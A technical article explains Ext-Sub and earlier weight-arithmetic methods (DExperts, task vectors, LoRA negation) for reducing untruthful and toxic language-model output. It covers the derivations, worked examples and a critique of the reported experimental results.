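# Ext-Sub: reducing untruthful and toxic output by subtracting part of a fine-tuned module

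## Subtracting a harmful fine-tune from a language model, 2021 to mid-2023

Extraction-before-Subtraction (Ext-Sub) is a method for making a language model less untruthful or less toxic by editing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) train one small add-on module on ordinary instructions and another on false or toxic answers, then subtract part of the second module from the first. They subtract only part of it because a module trained to give bad answers also learns to write, so subtracting all of it can damage the model as well as remove the fault.

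### Fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model gets its general abilities from pre-training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset. If the dataset pairs instructions with good responses, this is called instruction tuning, and it turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new use needs its own full-sized copy of the model. Each copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

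LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids the copies. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns an input vector x of k numbers into an output vector h of d numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze such a matrix W and train a correction beside it:

h = Wx + BAx

W has d rows and k columns. B is d × r and A is r × k, so their product BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, so B and A together hold only r(d + k) numbers, while W holds dk. For a square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, and a rank of 4, that is 98,304 numbers to train instead of about 151 million. The method relies on the assumption that adapting a trained model takes only a simple change to each matrix, one with few independent directions. The experiments supported this assumption, since a rank of one or two could be enough even on GPT-3. At rank 4, with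 only two of the matrices in each attention layer adapted, the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins unchanged. After training, a user can add BA to W and run the model at its usual speed, or later subtract BA to recover the original W. The changes from fine-tuning therefore form a separate object, called a parameter-efficient module (or just module), that people can store, swap and do arithmetic on.

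### Experts and anti-experts

The names "expert" and "anti-expert" come from a method that left the weights alone. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, ran three language models side by side and combined their predictions while the text was being written. Before choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Write z for the logits of the base model, z⁺ for those of an expert fine-tuned on acceptable text, and z⁻ for those of an anti-expert fine-tuned on the kind of text to avoid. DExperts draws the next token from

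softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and α sets how hard to steer. A token that the expert and the anti-expert score equally keeps its original score. The steering acts only where the two disagree.

Liu and colleagues trained the pair on online comments that people had labeled for toxicity, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic, and used both models to steer GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The chance that a prompt produced at least one toxic continuation was 52% without steering and 12.8% with DExperts.

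The steered text was somewhat less fluent. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to each token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A larger GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 25.5 on the unsteered text and 32.4 on the steered text.

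One variant replaced the expert with the base model, which changes the logits to (1 + α)z − αz⁻. The chance of a toxic continuation was still low, at 19.1%, but perplexity jumped to 52.0 and the continuations became more repetitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker contrast between the base model and the anti-expert. That makes sense, because the expert had learned from the same sort of comments as the anti-expert, so the difference between them cancelled most of what online comments have in common and left mainly the toxicity. Without the expert, the subtraction probably also suppresses ordinary features of the anti-expert's writing.

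### Moving the subtraction into the weights

DExperts has to run its extra models for every token. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, did the subtraction once, on the weights. Let θ₀ be all the weights of a model before fine-tuning and θ₁ the weights after it. The task vector is the difference:

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding it back with a scaling factor λ gives θ₀ + λτ, which at λ = 1 is simply the fine-tuned model. Negation goes the other way:

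θ_new = θ₀ − λτ

To make a model less toxic, researchers first fine-tune a copy to be more toxic, then move the original weights in the opposite direction. Experiments show that reversing the weight change often reverses the behaviour, though this isn't guaranteed mathematically because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights. With a large image classifier, negation cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

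For text, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic entries from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity scores. They then generated 1,000 texts from each version of the model and had an automatic classifier, Detoxify, judge them. As a check on general language ability they measured each model's own perplexity on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles. (DExperts measured perplexity on generated text, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.)

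| GPT-2 Large | Toxic generations | Perplexity on WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Gradient ascent trains the model on the toxic comments with the sign of the objective reversed, so that the model becomes worse at predicting them. This removed all the toxicity, but also the model's language ability. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments did worse than negation on both measures. The random vector had no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

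Ilharco and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest value that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The half-point increase in perplexity is therefore a limit they chose, and the result is how much toxicity they could remove within it. On GPT-2 Small, the same rule gave a much smaller reduction, from 3.7% to 2.5%. They also found, in the image experiments, that negation works poorly when the fine-tuning itself achieved little. If a model already strongly shows the unwanted behaviour, training it to do more of the same gives no clear direction to reverse.

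This line of work is often called "unlearning", which here means weakening a behaviour. The experiments measure how often the behaviour appears and do not prove that particular training data has lost its influence.

### Subtracting LoRA modules

In June 2023 Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, carried negation over to LoRA. The first obstacle is elementary. To negate a full set of weight changes, one flips the sign of every number. Do that to a LoRA module and nothing happens, because the two minus signs cancel:

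(−B)(−A) = BA

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a toxic LoRA module made 34.3% of GPT-2 Large's outputs toxic. Flipping the signs of both matrices left the figure unchanged, because (−B)(−A) = BA. They therefore negate only B, which gives (−B)A = −BA. This reduced toxic outputs to 0.1%, from 5.8% in the original model, and raised perplexity only from 16.4 to 16.7. Negating a full fine-tune in the same setting reduced toxic outputs to 2.0% at best. They suspect that LoRA does less unintended damage because it changes fewer parameters.

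They then tried the method on a model that follows instructions. Alpaca-LoRA is a version of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, with a LoRA module trained on instructions and responses. To get toxic training data, Zhang and colleagues took toxic comments and had ChatGPT write instructions to which each comment could be the reply, which produced 26,792 pairs. They did not train a toxic module from scratch. They started from the Alpaca-LoRA module, M, and trained it further on the toxic pairs to get a toxic module, T. Then they subtracted only the change that the toxic training had made:

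M − λ(T − M) = (1 + λ)M − λT

Ext-Sub with λ = 0.4 reduced toxic responses from 20% to 6% and the average toxicity score from 0.321 to 0.158 on 100 instructions that invited toxic replies. Neither model produced a toxic response to any of the 100 ordinary instructions.

Helpfulness held up fairly well. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 gave the detoxified model 7.13 on the toxic instructions, up from 6.85 for the original, and 7.63 on the ordinary ones, down from 7.87. Human judges similarly preferred the detoxified model's answer to 36% of the toxic instructions and the original's to 24%, but on ordinary instructions they preferred the detoxified model's answer 27% of the time and the original's 31%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance on ordinary instructions did not suffer. However, each group had only 100 instructions and the human judges were the researchers themselves, so the slight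 dip could be noise or a small real loss.

LoRA's two-matrix form causes a further complication. Zhang and colleagues combine modules by adding the A matrices together and the B matrices together. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the documentation of a software library that implements their rule, spells it out: when a module has a negative weight, only its B matrix takes the minus sign. Suppose an expert has the update B₁A₁ and an anti-expert B₂A₂. Subtracting the anti-expert with weight λ then gives

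(B₁ − λB₂)(A₁ + λA₂) = B₁A₁ − λ²B₂A₂ + λ(B₁A₂ − B₂A₁)

The last bracket holds cross terms, each of which multiplies a matrix from one module by a matrix from the other. These matrices were never trained together, so there is no reason to expect their product to do anything useful. The anti-expert's own update is also subtracted with weight λ² instead of λ, so setting λ to 0.4 gives a weight of 0.16. Multiplying each module's matrices before subtracting avoids both problems, since the result is B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂.

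Evidence of how much the cross terms hurt comes mainly from later work on adding modules. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined LoRA modules for eight image-recognition tasks. With a small vision model, average accuracy was 62.4% when they added the matrices separately and 74.1% when they added the products. With a larger model, the gap narrowed to about four points. Those figures do not transfer directly to subtraction in a language model, but they are a good reason to work on the products, as Hu, Li and colleagues do in Ext-Sub. The result can take more space to store, because the difference between two rank-r products can have rank 2r, which does not fit in a pair of matrices as thin as the originals.

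### What else an anti-expert has learned

Working on the products makes the subtraction exact, but it leaves open what ought to be subtracted. The simplest answer is direct subtraction, which takes the whole anti-expert W⁻ away from the expert W⁺:

W⁺ − λW⁻

Hu, Li and colleagues object that the anti-expert learns useful skills as well as errors. To invent a plausible falsehood, a model must write grammatically, keep a narrative coherent and understand the instruction well enough to stay on topic. The expert learns some of the same skills, so direct subtraction removes them along with the errors.

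A little algebra shows the size of the problem. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the expert is g + e and the anti-expert g + d, where g is the skill they share, d is the fault and e is whatever else the expert learned. Direct subtraction gives

(1 − λ)g + e − λd

so every increase in λ that removes more of the fault also removes more of the shared skill, and at λ = 1 none of it is left. The Alpaca-LoRA experiment was gentler than this. There the toxic module grew out of the good one, so if M is g and T is g + d, the formula gives g − λd and the shared skill survives intact. Hu, Li and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues as the source of direct subtraction, but the version they describe lacks this safeguard.

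The same reasoning suggests why the problem was less visible with GPT-2. GPT-2's command of English lay in its pre-trained weights, and the subtracted vector held only the changes from training on toxic comments. In an instruction-tuned model, the module carries much of the ability to follow instructions. The overlap between the expert and the untruthful anti-expert in Ext-Sub is also likely to be large, because the anti-expert learns from false answers to the same instructions that the expert learns from. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for unrelated image tasks are close to perpendicular, while those for related tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, point in more similar directions.

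Direct evidence that the anti-expert holds useful skills is weaker than the argument for it. Hu, Li and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B with each module attached on benchmarks of knowledge, school mathematics and reasoning. It averaged 25.1 with the expert and 23.6 with the untruthful anti-expert, so training on falsehoods had clearly not ruined the model. But the frozen LLaMA weights could account for most of either score, so the comparison cannot show how much skill the anti-expert module itself contains. Subtracting the module gives better evidence. In their tests, direct subtraction at higher values of λ produced broken, repetitive text. Ext-Sub tries to prevent this by estimating what the two modules share and subtracting only the rest of the anti-expert.

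## How Ext-Sub splits and subtracts the anti-expert module

Ext-Sub combines two trained modules, an expert W⁺ and an anti-expert W⁻, by arithmetic, with no further training. W⁺ and W⁻ are the LoRA products BA for one of the model's weight matrices, so each has d rows of k numbers. Ext-Sub compares the two matrices row by row, then does the same for every other matrix that has a LoRA update.

LoRA adds BAx to the layer's output, so row i of BA, vᵢ, adds the dot product vᵢ · x to the i-th number in that output. The row's direction determines which inputs change the number, and its length determines how strongly. Hu, Li and colleagues hypothesise that different directions correspond to different capabilities and that the values in the row represent the strength of the capability.

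This is a strong assumption, and they don't test it separately. A skill such as staying on topic presumably depends on many rows across many layers, while Ext-Sub handles each row on its own. The file size of the project's released expert module, *llama-7b_alpaca-gpt4_lora*, implies that it has 262,144 rows, with 4,096 in each of two matrices per layer across LLaMA-7B's 32 layers.

### The algorithm

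For each expert row v⁺ and the anti-expert row v⁻ in the same position, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide each row by its own length to get two unit vectors, u⁺ = v⁺/|v⁺| and u⁻ = v⁻/|v⁻|.
2. Add them. The sum s = u⁺ + u⁻ points along the bisector, the direction halfway between the two rows.
3. Project v⁻ onto s, which gives (v⁻ · s / |s|²) s. This is the general component.
4. Take the general component away from v⁻. The remainder is the deficiency component, Ext(v⁻).
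5. Subtract the remainder from the expert row: v′ = v⁺ − λ Ext(v⁻).

The new rows, stacked in order, form the edited module W′.

The reasoning is that both modules have learned to write, so what they have in common should lie between them, and what makes the anti-expert different should lie at right angles to that. Without the division in step 1, the longer row would pull the sum towards itself. (The paper's equation for step 3, as printed, gives only the length of the projection. Its algorithm listing asks for the projection itself, which is a vector.)

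Rows of two numbers are enough to see how this works. Take v⁺ = (5, 0), v⁻ = (3, 4) and λ = 1. Both rows have length 5, so the unit vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their sum is s = (1.6, 0.8). Then v⁻ · s = 8 and |s|² = 3.2, so the projection is 2.5 times s:

general component = (4, 2)

deficiency component = (3, 4) − (4, 2) = (−1, 2)

v′ = (5, 0) − (−1, 2) = (6, −2)

Direct subtraction with the same λ gives (5, 0) − (3, 4) = (2, −4). This reduces the first coordinate, the component along the expert's direction, from 5 to 2, whereas Ext-Sub raises it to 6.

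### A shorter formula for the same edit

The increase from 5 to 6 is not specific to this example. Hu, Li and colleagues do not give the formula below, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

Since u⁺ and u⁻ have the same length, their sum and their difference are perpendicular:

(u⁻ + u⁺) · (u⁻ − u⁺) = |u⁻|² − |u⁺|² = 0

The vector u⁻ is half the sum plus half the difference. Multiplying by |v⁻| therefore splits v⁻ into a part along the bisector and a part at right angles to it, which are exactly the two components that the algorithm computes:

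general component = (|v⁻|/2)(u⁺ + u⁻)

Ext(v⁻) = (|v⁻|/2)(u⁻ − u⁺)

Putting the second line into step 5 gives

v′ = (1 + λ|v⁻| / (2|v⁺|)) v⁺ − (λ/2) v⁻

Ext-Sub therefore subtracts the whole anti-expert row at half the stated weight and lengthens the expert row to compensate. In the example, this gives 1.5 × (5, 0) − 0.5 × (3, 4) = (6, −2), the same result as before.

The formula uses the lengths of the two rows but not their dot product, the usual measure of how much two vectors overlap. So for rows of given lengths, the weights on v⁺ and v⁻ are the same whether the rows are nearly parallel or perpendicular, which is surprising for a method meant to find what two modules share.

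When the two rows are equally long, the formula becomes

v′ = v⁺ + (λ/2)(v⁺ − v⁻)

This moves the expert away from the anti-expert along the line that joins them. Later work on contrastive weight steering uses this kind of contrast explicitly. The formula also has the same form as Zhang and colleagues' edit to Alpaca-LoRA, (1 + λ)M − λT, with λ/2 in place of λ, although Ext-Sub trains its two modules separately.

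Equal values of λ therefore mean quite different edits in the two methods. If the rows are equally long, one can rewrite Ext-Sub as direct subtraction with a smaller weight, followed by an enlargement of the whole result:

v′ = (1 + λ/2) [v⁺ − (λ/(2 + λ)) v⁻]

| λ in Ext-Sub | Same mixture in direct subtraction | Enlargement of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | λ = 0.09 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | λ = 0.33 | 1.5 times |
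| 2 | λ = 0.50 | 2 times |
| 3 | λ = 0.60 | 2.5 times |

However large λ gets, Ext-Sub's mixture never reaches that of direct subtraction at λ = 1. In the experiments, direct subtraction began to produce repetitive text when λ was above 0.6, while the best settings for Ext-Sub were at most 2. Some of Ext-Sub's apparent stability may simply come from the same λ producing a gentler mixture. The two edits still differ because of the enlargement.

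### What the edit preserves

The formula also shows that Ext-Sub can preserve a response on which the two modules agree. For the input x = (2, 1), the expert row in the example gives (5, 0) · (2, 1) = 10, and the anti-expert row also gives 10. After Ext-Sub the response is still (6, −2) · (2, 1) = 10, whereas after direct subtraction it is 0.

With rows of equal length, this holds for every λ and every input on which the two rows agree, because the edit adds only a multiple of v⁺ − v⁻. DExperts has the same property for tokens. In the earlier idealisation, where the expert is g + e and the anti-expert g + d, Ext-Sub gives

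g + e + (λ/2)(e − d)

Ext-Sub keeps all of the shared skill g, while direct subtraction does not. This is a good reason to expect Ext-Sub to do less damage, even if directions don't correspond to capabilities.

The guarantee weakens when the rows differ in length. The weight on g is then 1 + (λ/2)(|v⁻|/|v⁺| − 1). At λ = 1, an anti-expert row twice as long as the expert's raises the shared part to 1.5 times its original strength, and a row half as long lowers it to 0.75 times. Hu, Li and colleagues do not report row lengths, so it is hard to say how close to equal they were.

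### Whether the two components are skill and fault

The algorithm computes the general component by projecting v⁻ onto a single line, the bisector of the rows v⁺ and v⁻. Hu, Li and colleagues instead describe this as a projection onto a unique hyperplane between the two rows, which would have k − 1 dimensions in a k-dimensional space. Both projections give the same result if the hyperplane is taken to be the set of all vectors that make equal angles with v⁺ and v⁻, which contains the bisector.

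Their account of the deficiency component has a more serious problem. They argue that it overlaps little with the expert and is therefore safe to subtract. But it is perpendicular to the bisector, and the expert doesn't lie on the bisector. If θ is the angle between the two rows, then

Ext(v⁻) · u⁺ = −(|v⁻|/2)(1 − cos θ)

This is negative unless the rows are parallel, in which case the deficiency component is zero. Otherwise, the deficiency component points partly away from the expert row, so subtracting it extends the expert row in its own direction. Ext-Sub therefore never shortens an expert row. In the example, the row grows from length 5 to about 6.3 at λ = 1 and 8.1 at λ = 2. Some of the benefit could come from this strengthening of the expert rather than from removing anything from the anti-expert.

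The problem is clearest when the two rows are perpendicular. Let v⁺ = (5, 0) and v⁻ = (0, 5). The algorithm gives a general component of (2.5, 2.5), which is 71% as long as the anti-expert row, although one would expect zero because neither row has any part along the other. Half of this vector's squared length comes from the expert's direction, where the anti-expert row has no component. The deficiency component is (−2.5, 2.5), and the new row at λ = 1 is (7.5, −2.5). If everything in that anti-expert row were harmful, Ext-Sub would subtract only half of it and would also increase the expert row's first entry from 5 to 7.5.

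In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) conclude that the LoRA modules they tested are largely perpendicular. They compared modules trained on behaviour to keep with modules trained on behaviour to remove, in a newer model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. For each layer, they found the eight output directions that each module changed most and scored how far the two sets overlapped. The average score was between 0.040 and 0.048 for toxicity, coding and recognising names in text. They give the scale as 0 to 1, and although two identical sets would score only 0.35 by their formula, the overlap is still small.

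That finding does not settle the question for Ext-Sub, because overlap in output directions differs from the angle between matching rows, which are directions in the input. Ext-Sub's untruthful anti-expert is also trained on the same instructions as its expert, so the two probably have more in common than modules trained on unrelated data. The toxic anti-expert is trained on separate data and may be closer to what Xie and colleagues measured.

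They also found Ext-Sub unstable on all their tasks, and suspect that adding opposed modules is too simple a way to capture general knowledge. They loosely describe the general component as the plain sum of the two modules, which would make the deficiency component v⁻ − (v⁺ + v⁻) = −v⁺ and leave none of the anti-expert in the edit. But their objection also applies to the real algorithm, as the perpendicular example shows.

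The obvious alternative, ordinary orthogonal projection, treats only the part of v⁻ that lies along v⁺ as shared and subtracts the rest. In the original example, the shared part is (3, 0) and the rest is (0, 4). The table compares the methods at λ = 1. The expert and the anti-expert agree on the input (2, 1), and only the anti-expert responds to (0, 1).

| Method | Subtracted | New row | Response to (2, 1) | Response to (0, 1) |
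|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, unedited | nothing | (5, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Direct subtraction | (3, 4) | (2, −4) | 0 | −4 |
| Ext-Sub | (−1, 2) | (6, −2) | 10 | −2 |
| Orthogonal projection | (0, 4) | (5, −4) | 6 | −4 |

Orthogonal projection removes only the part of the anti-expert that has no overlap with the expert, which is what Hu, Li and colleagues say they want. If the two modules' rows are perpendicular, they share nothing, so it subtracts the whole anti-expert row. Unlike Ext-Sub, however, it changes the response to the input on which both modules agree. It also fails to subtract anything when the anti-expert points exactly the opposite way from the expert, because all of the anti-expert then lies along the expert's line. Only experiments can show which method works better in a language model.

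The same geometry helps with choosing training data. The length of the deficiency component is |v⁻| sin(θ/2), so rows 20° apart leave only 17% of the anti-expert row's length to subtract. In the notes to their code, Hu, Li and colleagues report that Ext-Sub tends to work better when the good and bad examples differ more, and that it doesn't need hard negatives (bad answers that closely resemble good ones). This fits the formula, provided that more different examples produce more different rows.

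When Ext-Sub is used to remove two faults, the order of the edits can change the result, because the first edit changes the expert row used in the second extraction. Direct subtraction of two anti-experts gives the same result in either order. If both Ext-Sub edits use the same λ, either order subtracts half-weight copies of the same two anti-expert rows, and the results differ only in how far and in which direction each step lengthens the expert row.

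### Weak and missing rows

Ext-Sub reduces both rows to unit vectors, so the length of the expert row doesn't affect the extraction. If the expert row in the example were (0.05, 0), a hundredth of its former length, the deficiency component would still be (−1, 2). The new row at λ = 1 would be (1.05, −2), which makes the expert's first coordinate 21 times as large. If training hardly affected the expert row, its direction may be mostly noise, and Ext-Sub then amplifies that noise in proportion to the length of the anti-expert row. This is one way the method could become unstable, though nobody has shown that it explains what Xie and colleagues saw.

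A row of zeros has no direction, and step 1 divides by zero. An untrained LoRA module consists entirely of such rows. After training, an exact zero is unlikely but possible. If only the anti-expert row is zero, it makes sense to leave the expert row unchanged, but if the expert row is zero, there is no obvious right answer. Software often avoids the division by keeping a zero row at zero, and the algorithm would then classify the whole anti-expert row as general and subtract nothing.

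The algorithm as written also fails when the two rows point in exactly opposite directions, because their unit vectors sum to zero, leaving no bisector to project onto. The short formula handles this case by making the entire anti-expert row the deficiency component, which is also the value the algorithm approaches as the angle nears 180°.

### Storing the edited module

Hu, Li and colleagues list storage as a drawback, because the edited module's rank can be too high for thin matrices to represent it accurately. However, the increase in size is modest and has an upper limit.

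The short formula shows why. Every new row is a multiple of the expert row minus λ/2 times the anti-expert row. Let C be the diagonal matrix that holds the multiples, one for each row. Then

W′ = CW⁺ − (λ/2)W⁻

With W⁺ = B₁A₁ and W⁻ = B₂A₂, the product CW⁺ equals (CB₁)A₁. Multiplying rows by separate numbers changes B₁ but leaves A₁ alone, so it cannot raise the rank. The whole edit is then

W′ = [CB₁, −(λ/2)B₂] × [A₁ stacked on A₂]

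The left-hand matrix has 2r columns and the right-hand matrix has 2r rows, so the result is an ordinary LoRA module of rank at most 2r, as with direct subtraction. Hu, Li and colleagues used r = 16, so a module of rank 32 can store the result exactly, apart from rounding.

This would double the file size, from 16.8 megabytes for the released expert module to about 34 for the edited one. Storing the same updates as full matrices would take about 2.1 gigabytes at the same precision.

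PEFT, the library on which Ext-Sub's code is based, already supports most of this. Its concatenation option, described in Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, joins the matrices of two LoRA modules so that the result acts as if both were active with chosen weights. This avoids the cross terms, as *LoRA Soups* (2024) notes. Concatenation normally applies one weight to each module, but Ext-Sub needs a different multiple for each expert row, so one has to multiply the rows of B₁ by C first. PEFT also scales BA by a fixed factor when it runs a module, so one has to account for that factor when storing the matrices.

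Calculating C also doesn't require the full matrices, only the two sets of row lengths. If b is a row of B, the matching row of BA is bA, and its squared length is b(AAᵀ)bᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. For r = 16, AAᵀ is only a 16 × 16 matrix.

To keep the original file size, one can compress the result back to rank 16 with a singular value decomposition, which finds the closest matrix of a given rank. Hugging Face offers this option too, but warns that it needs a lot of GPU memory. The compression is approximate and could discard part of the edit.

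## What the 2023 experiments measured

Hu, Li and colleagues tested Ext-Sub mainly on LLaMA-7B, with direct subtraction as the baseline. Ext-Sub made one expert slightly more truthful and hardly changed the truthfulness of another expert's written answers. It reduced toxicity more clearly, but the strongest of those edits also weakened the model's reasoning ability.

### Training the modules

The researchers trained one expert on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions with answers by GPT-4, and another on WizardLM-70k, a set of more complex instructions. Every LoRA module had rank 16, so training updated 0.124% of the model's parameters. Each run made two passes over its data.

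Hu, Li and colleagues trained one untruthful anti-expert for each instruction set, using false answers to the same instructions. They asked ChatGPT to play a "Lie generator" and change the facts slightly, so that each answer seemed correct but was wrong. GPT-4 wrote the Alpaca expert's training answers and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so the Alpaca expert and its untruthful anti-expert may differ in style as well as in truthfulness. The researchers used a single toxic anti-expert with both experts, and trained it on the instructions that Zhang and colleagues had built around toxic comments from Civil Comments.

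### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the one correct option a higher probability than any other. Hu, Li and colleagues also had the models write their own answers and asked ChatGPT whether each was true. HaluEval, a second benchmark, tests whether a model ranks correct text above invented text in answers to questions (QA) and in summaries of documents (Summary). All figures below are percentages.

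| Module | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, judged true | HaluEval, QA | HaluEval, Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 expert | 33.3 | 31.3 | 69.0 | 47.4 |
| Direct subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 33.5 | 32.3 | 70.6 | 49.6 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | 35.0 | 33.7 | 70.3 | 48.1 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 2 (best) | 36.0 | 34.6 | 72.2 | 49.3 |
| WizardLM expert | 31.3 | 25.0 | 75.8 | 47.5 |
| Direct subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 32.4 | 24.8 | 77.5 | 49.8 |
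| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 79.2 | 48.5 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 0.6 (best) | 32.2 | 25.5 | 77.9 | 48.1 |

With the Alpaca expert, Ext-Sub at λ = 2 did better than direct subtraction on all six TruthfulQA measures that Hu, Li and colleagues report. On MC1, it answered about 22 more of the 817 questions correctly than the unedited expert did. When ChatGPT judged one of the edited model's answers true, it nearly always judged it helpful too, so the model did not improve by dodging questions. About two thirds of its answers were still false.

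The WizardLM results are much weaker. The best setting raised judged truthfulness by half a point, or about four questions, and λ = 1 lowered it slightly. (λ = 0.6 is the "best" setting for written answers only, since λ = 1 scored higher on MC1 and on both parts of HaluEval.)

Direct subtraction scored higher than Ext-Sub on HaluEval's summaries with both experts. Hu, Li and colleagues suggest that their false answers included few summaries that contradicted their source. That could explain why the gains are small, but not why direct subtraction gained more from the same anti-expert. The scores are also hard to interpret because every model in the table scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing between the correct and invented summaries in each HaluEval pair.

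Hu, Li and colleagues also tried each expert with the other dataset's anti-expert. At λ = 1, the Alpaca expert with the WizardLM anti-expert reached 36.1% on MC1 and 34.9% on judged truthfulness, slightly better than with its own anti-expert at λ = 2. This fits their remark that Ext-Sub works better when the good and bad examples differ more. With the Alpaca anti-expert, the WizardLM expert got better at picking out true answers (MC1 rose from 31.3% to 33.9%) but worse at writing them (judged truthfulness fell from 25.0% to 22.8%).

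### Degeneration as λ grows

Hu, Li and colleagues measured degeneration as the share of four-word sequences that repeat within the generated text. With the Alpaca expert, direct subtraction produced noticeably repetitive text when λ was above 0.6, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. Ext-Sub kept improving as λ grew and showed neither problem.

The paper illustrates the difference with a TruthfulQA question about whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life. The unedited expert answered that the tortoise is faster because its slow metabolism saves energy.

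| λ | Direct subtraction | Ext-Sub |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Still picks the tortoise | Gives the expert's wrong answer word for word |
| 0.6 | Picks the tortoise and repeats whole sentences | Calls the tortoise slower, but suggests that it might win in the long run |
| 1.0 | Alternates between the two animals in an endless invented dialogue | Says a hare is generally faster, with many qualifications |

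The invented dialogue at λ = 1 suggests that the model had lost its tendency to stop after one answer. Both modules would have learned that tendency, so direct subtraction should remove it.

But at the same λ, Ext-Sub subtracts proportionally less than direct subtraction does. When the rows have equal length, Ext-Sub at λ = 0.6 is equivalent to direct subtraction at about λ = 0.23, with the result multiplied by 1.3. In the tortoise example, it is therefore fairer to compare Ext-Sub at 0.6 with direct subtraction at 0.2. Neither produced broken text, but only Ext-Sub answered correctly.

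The WizardLM rows in the first table allow the same comparison on whole benchmarks. Ext-Sub at 0.6 and direct subtraction at 0.2 score within a point of each other on MC1, judged truthfulness and HaluEval's questions, but direct subtraction is 1.7 points ahead on the summaries. So when the mixtures are similar and the enlargement is small, the two methods perform about equally well on most of these measures.

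With the Alpaca expert, Ext-Sub did best at λ = 2, which corresponds to direct subtraction at λ = 0.5 with the result doubled. Direct subtraction did best at λ = 0.2, so raising λ further did not help it without the doubling. This suggests that much of Ext-Sub's advantage comes from the doubling, but without the row lengths that is only a guess.

### Toxicity and the cost to other skills

To measure toxicity, Hu, Li and colleagues used the 200 test instructions from Zhang and colleagues' Alpaca-LoRA experiment. They counted a response as toxic if the Detoxify classifier scored it above 0.8. Detoxify can misjudge garbled text, so they considered only settings with a repetition score below 20.

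The main text covers how editing affects the model's skills only for the truthfulness edits, with Ext-Sub at λ = 1. It reports slightly weaker reasoning, better instruction following and no significant loss overall. An appendix also gives scores for the toxicity edits. The last column below averages six scores from MMLU (factual knowledge), GSM (school mathematics) and Big-Bench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

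| Module | Toxic responses | Average toxicity score | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 expert | 12.5% | 0.164 | 25.1 |
| Direct subtraction, λ = 0.4 | 10.0% | 0.135 | 24.5 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 0.126 | 24.1 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 2 (best) | 6.0% | 0.108 | 22.6 |
| WizardLM expert | 14.5% | 0.207 | 25.0 |
| Direct subtraction, λ = 0.2 | 16.0% | 0.201 | 25.1 |
| Ext-Sub, λ = 1 | 13.5% | 0.195 | 24.2 |
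| Ext-Sub, λ = 1.4 (best) | 10.5% | 0.169 | 23.7 |

For both experts, the fewer toxic responses an edited module produced, the lower its ability score. The strongest Alpaca edit halved the toxic responses but scored lower on ability than the untruthful anti-expert, which averaged 23.6. Accuracy fell from 11.5% to 6.5% on school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, and from 31.4% to 25.9% on Big-Bench-Hard without it. These results contradict the claim that Ext-Sub removes the fault without affecting general skills, at least at the settings that reduced toxicity most.

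The truthfulness edits lowered average scores less than the toxicity edits did. At λ = 2, the Alpaca expert's average fell only from 25.1 to 24.8. A plausible reason is that the toxic anti-expert has less in common with the expert than the untruthful one does, so Ext-Sub's general component captures what they share less accurately.

The ability tests are also rather insensitive, because the models were weak to begin with. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and the expert scored about 33%. The mathematics test used only 200 problems, so the fall from 11.5% to 6.5% is ten problems.

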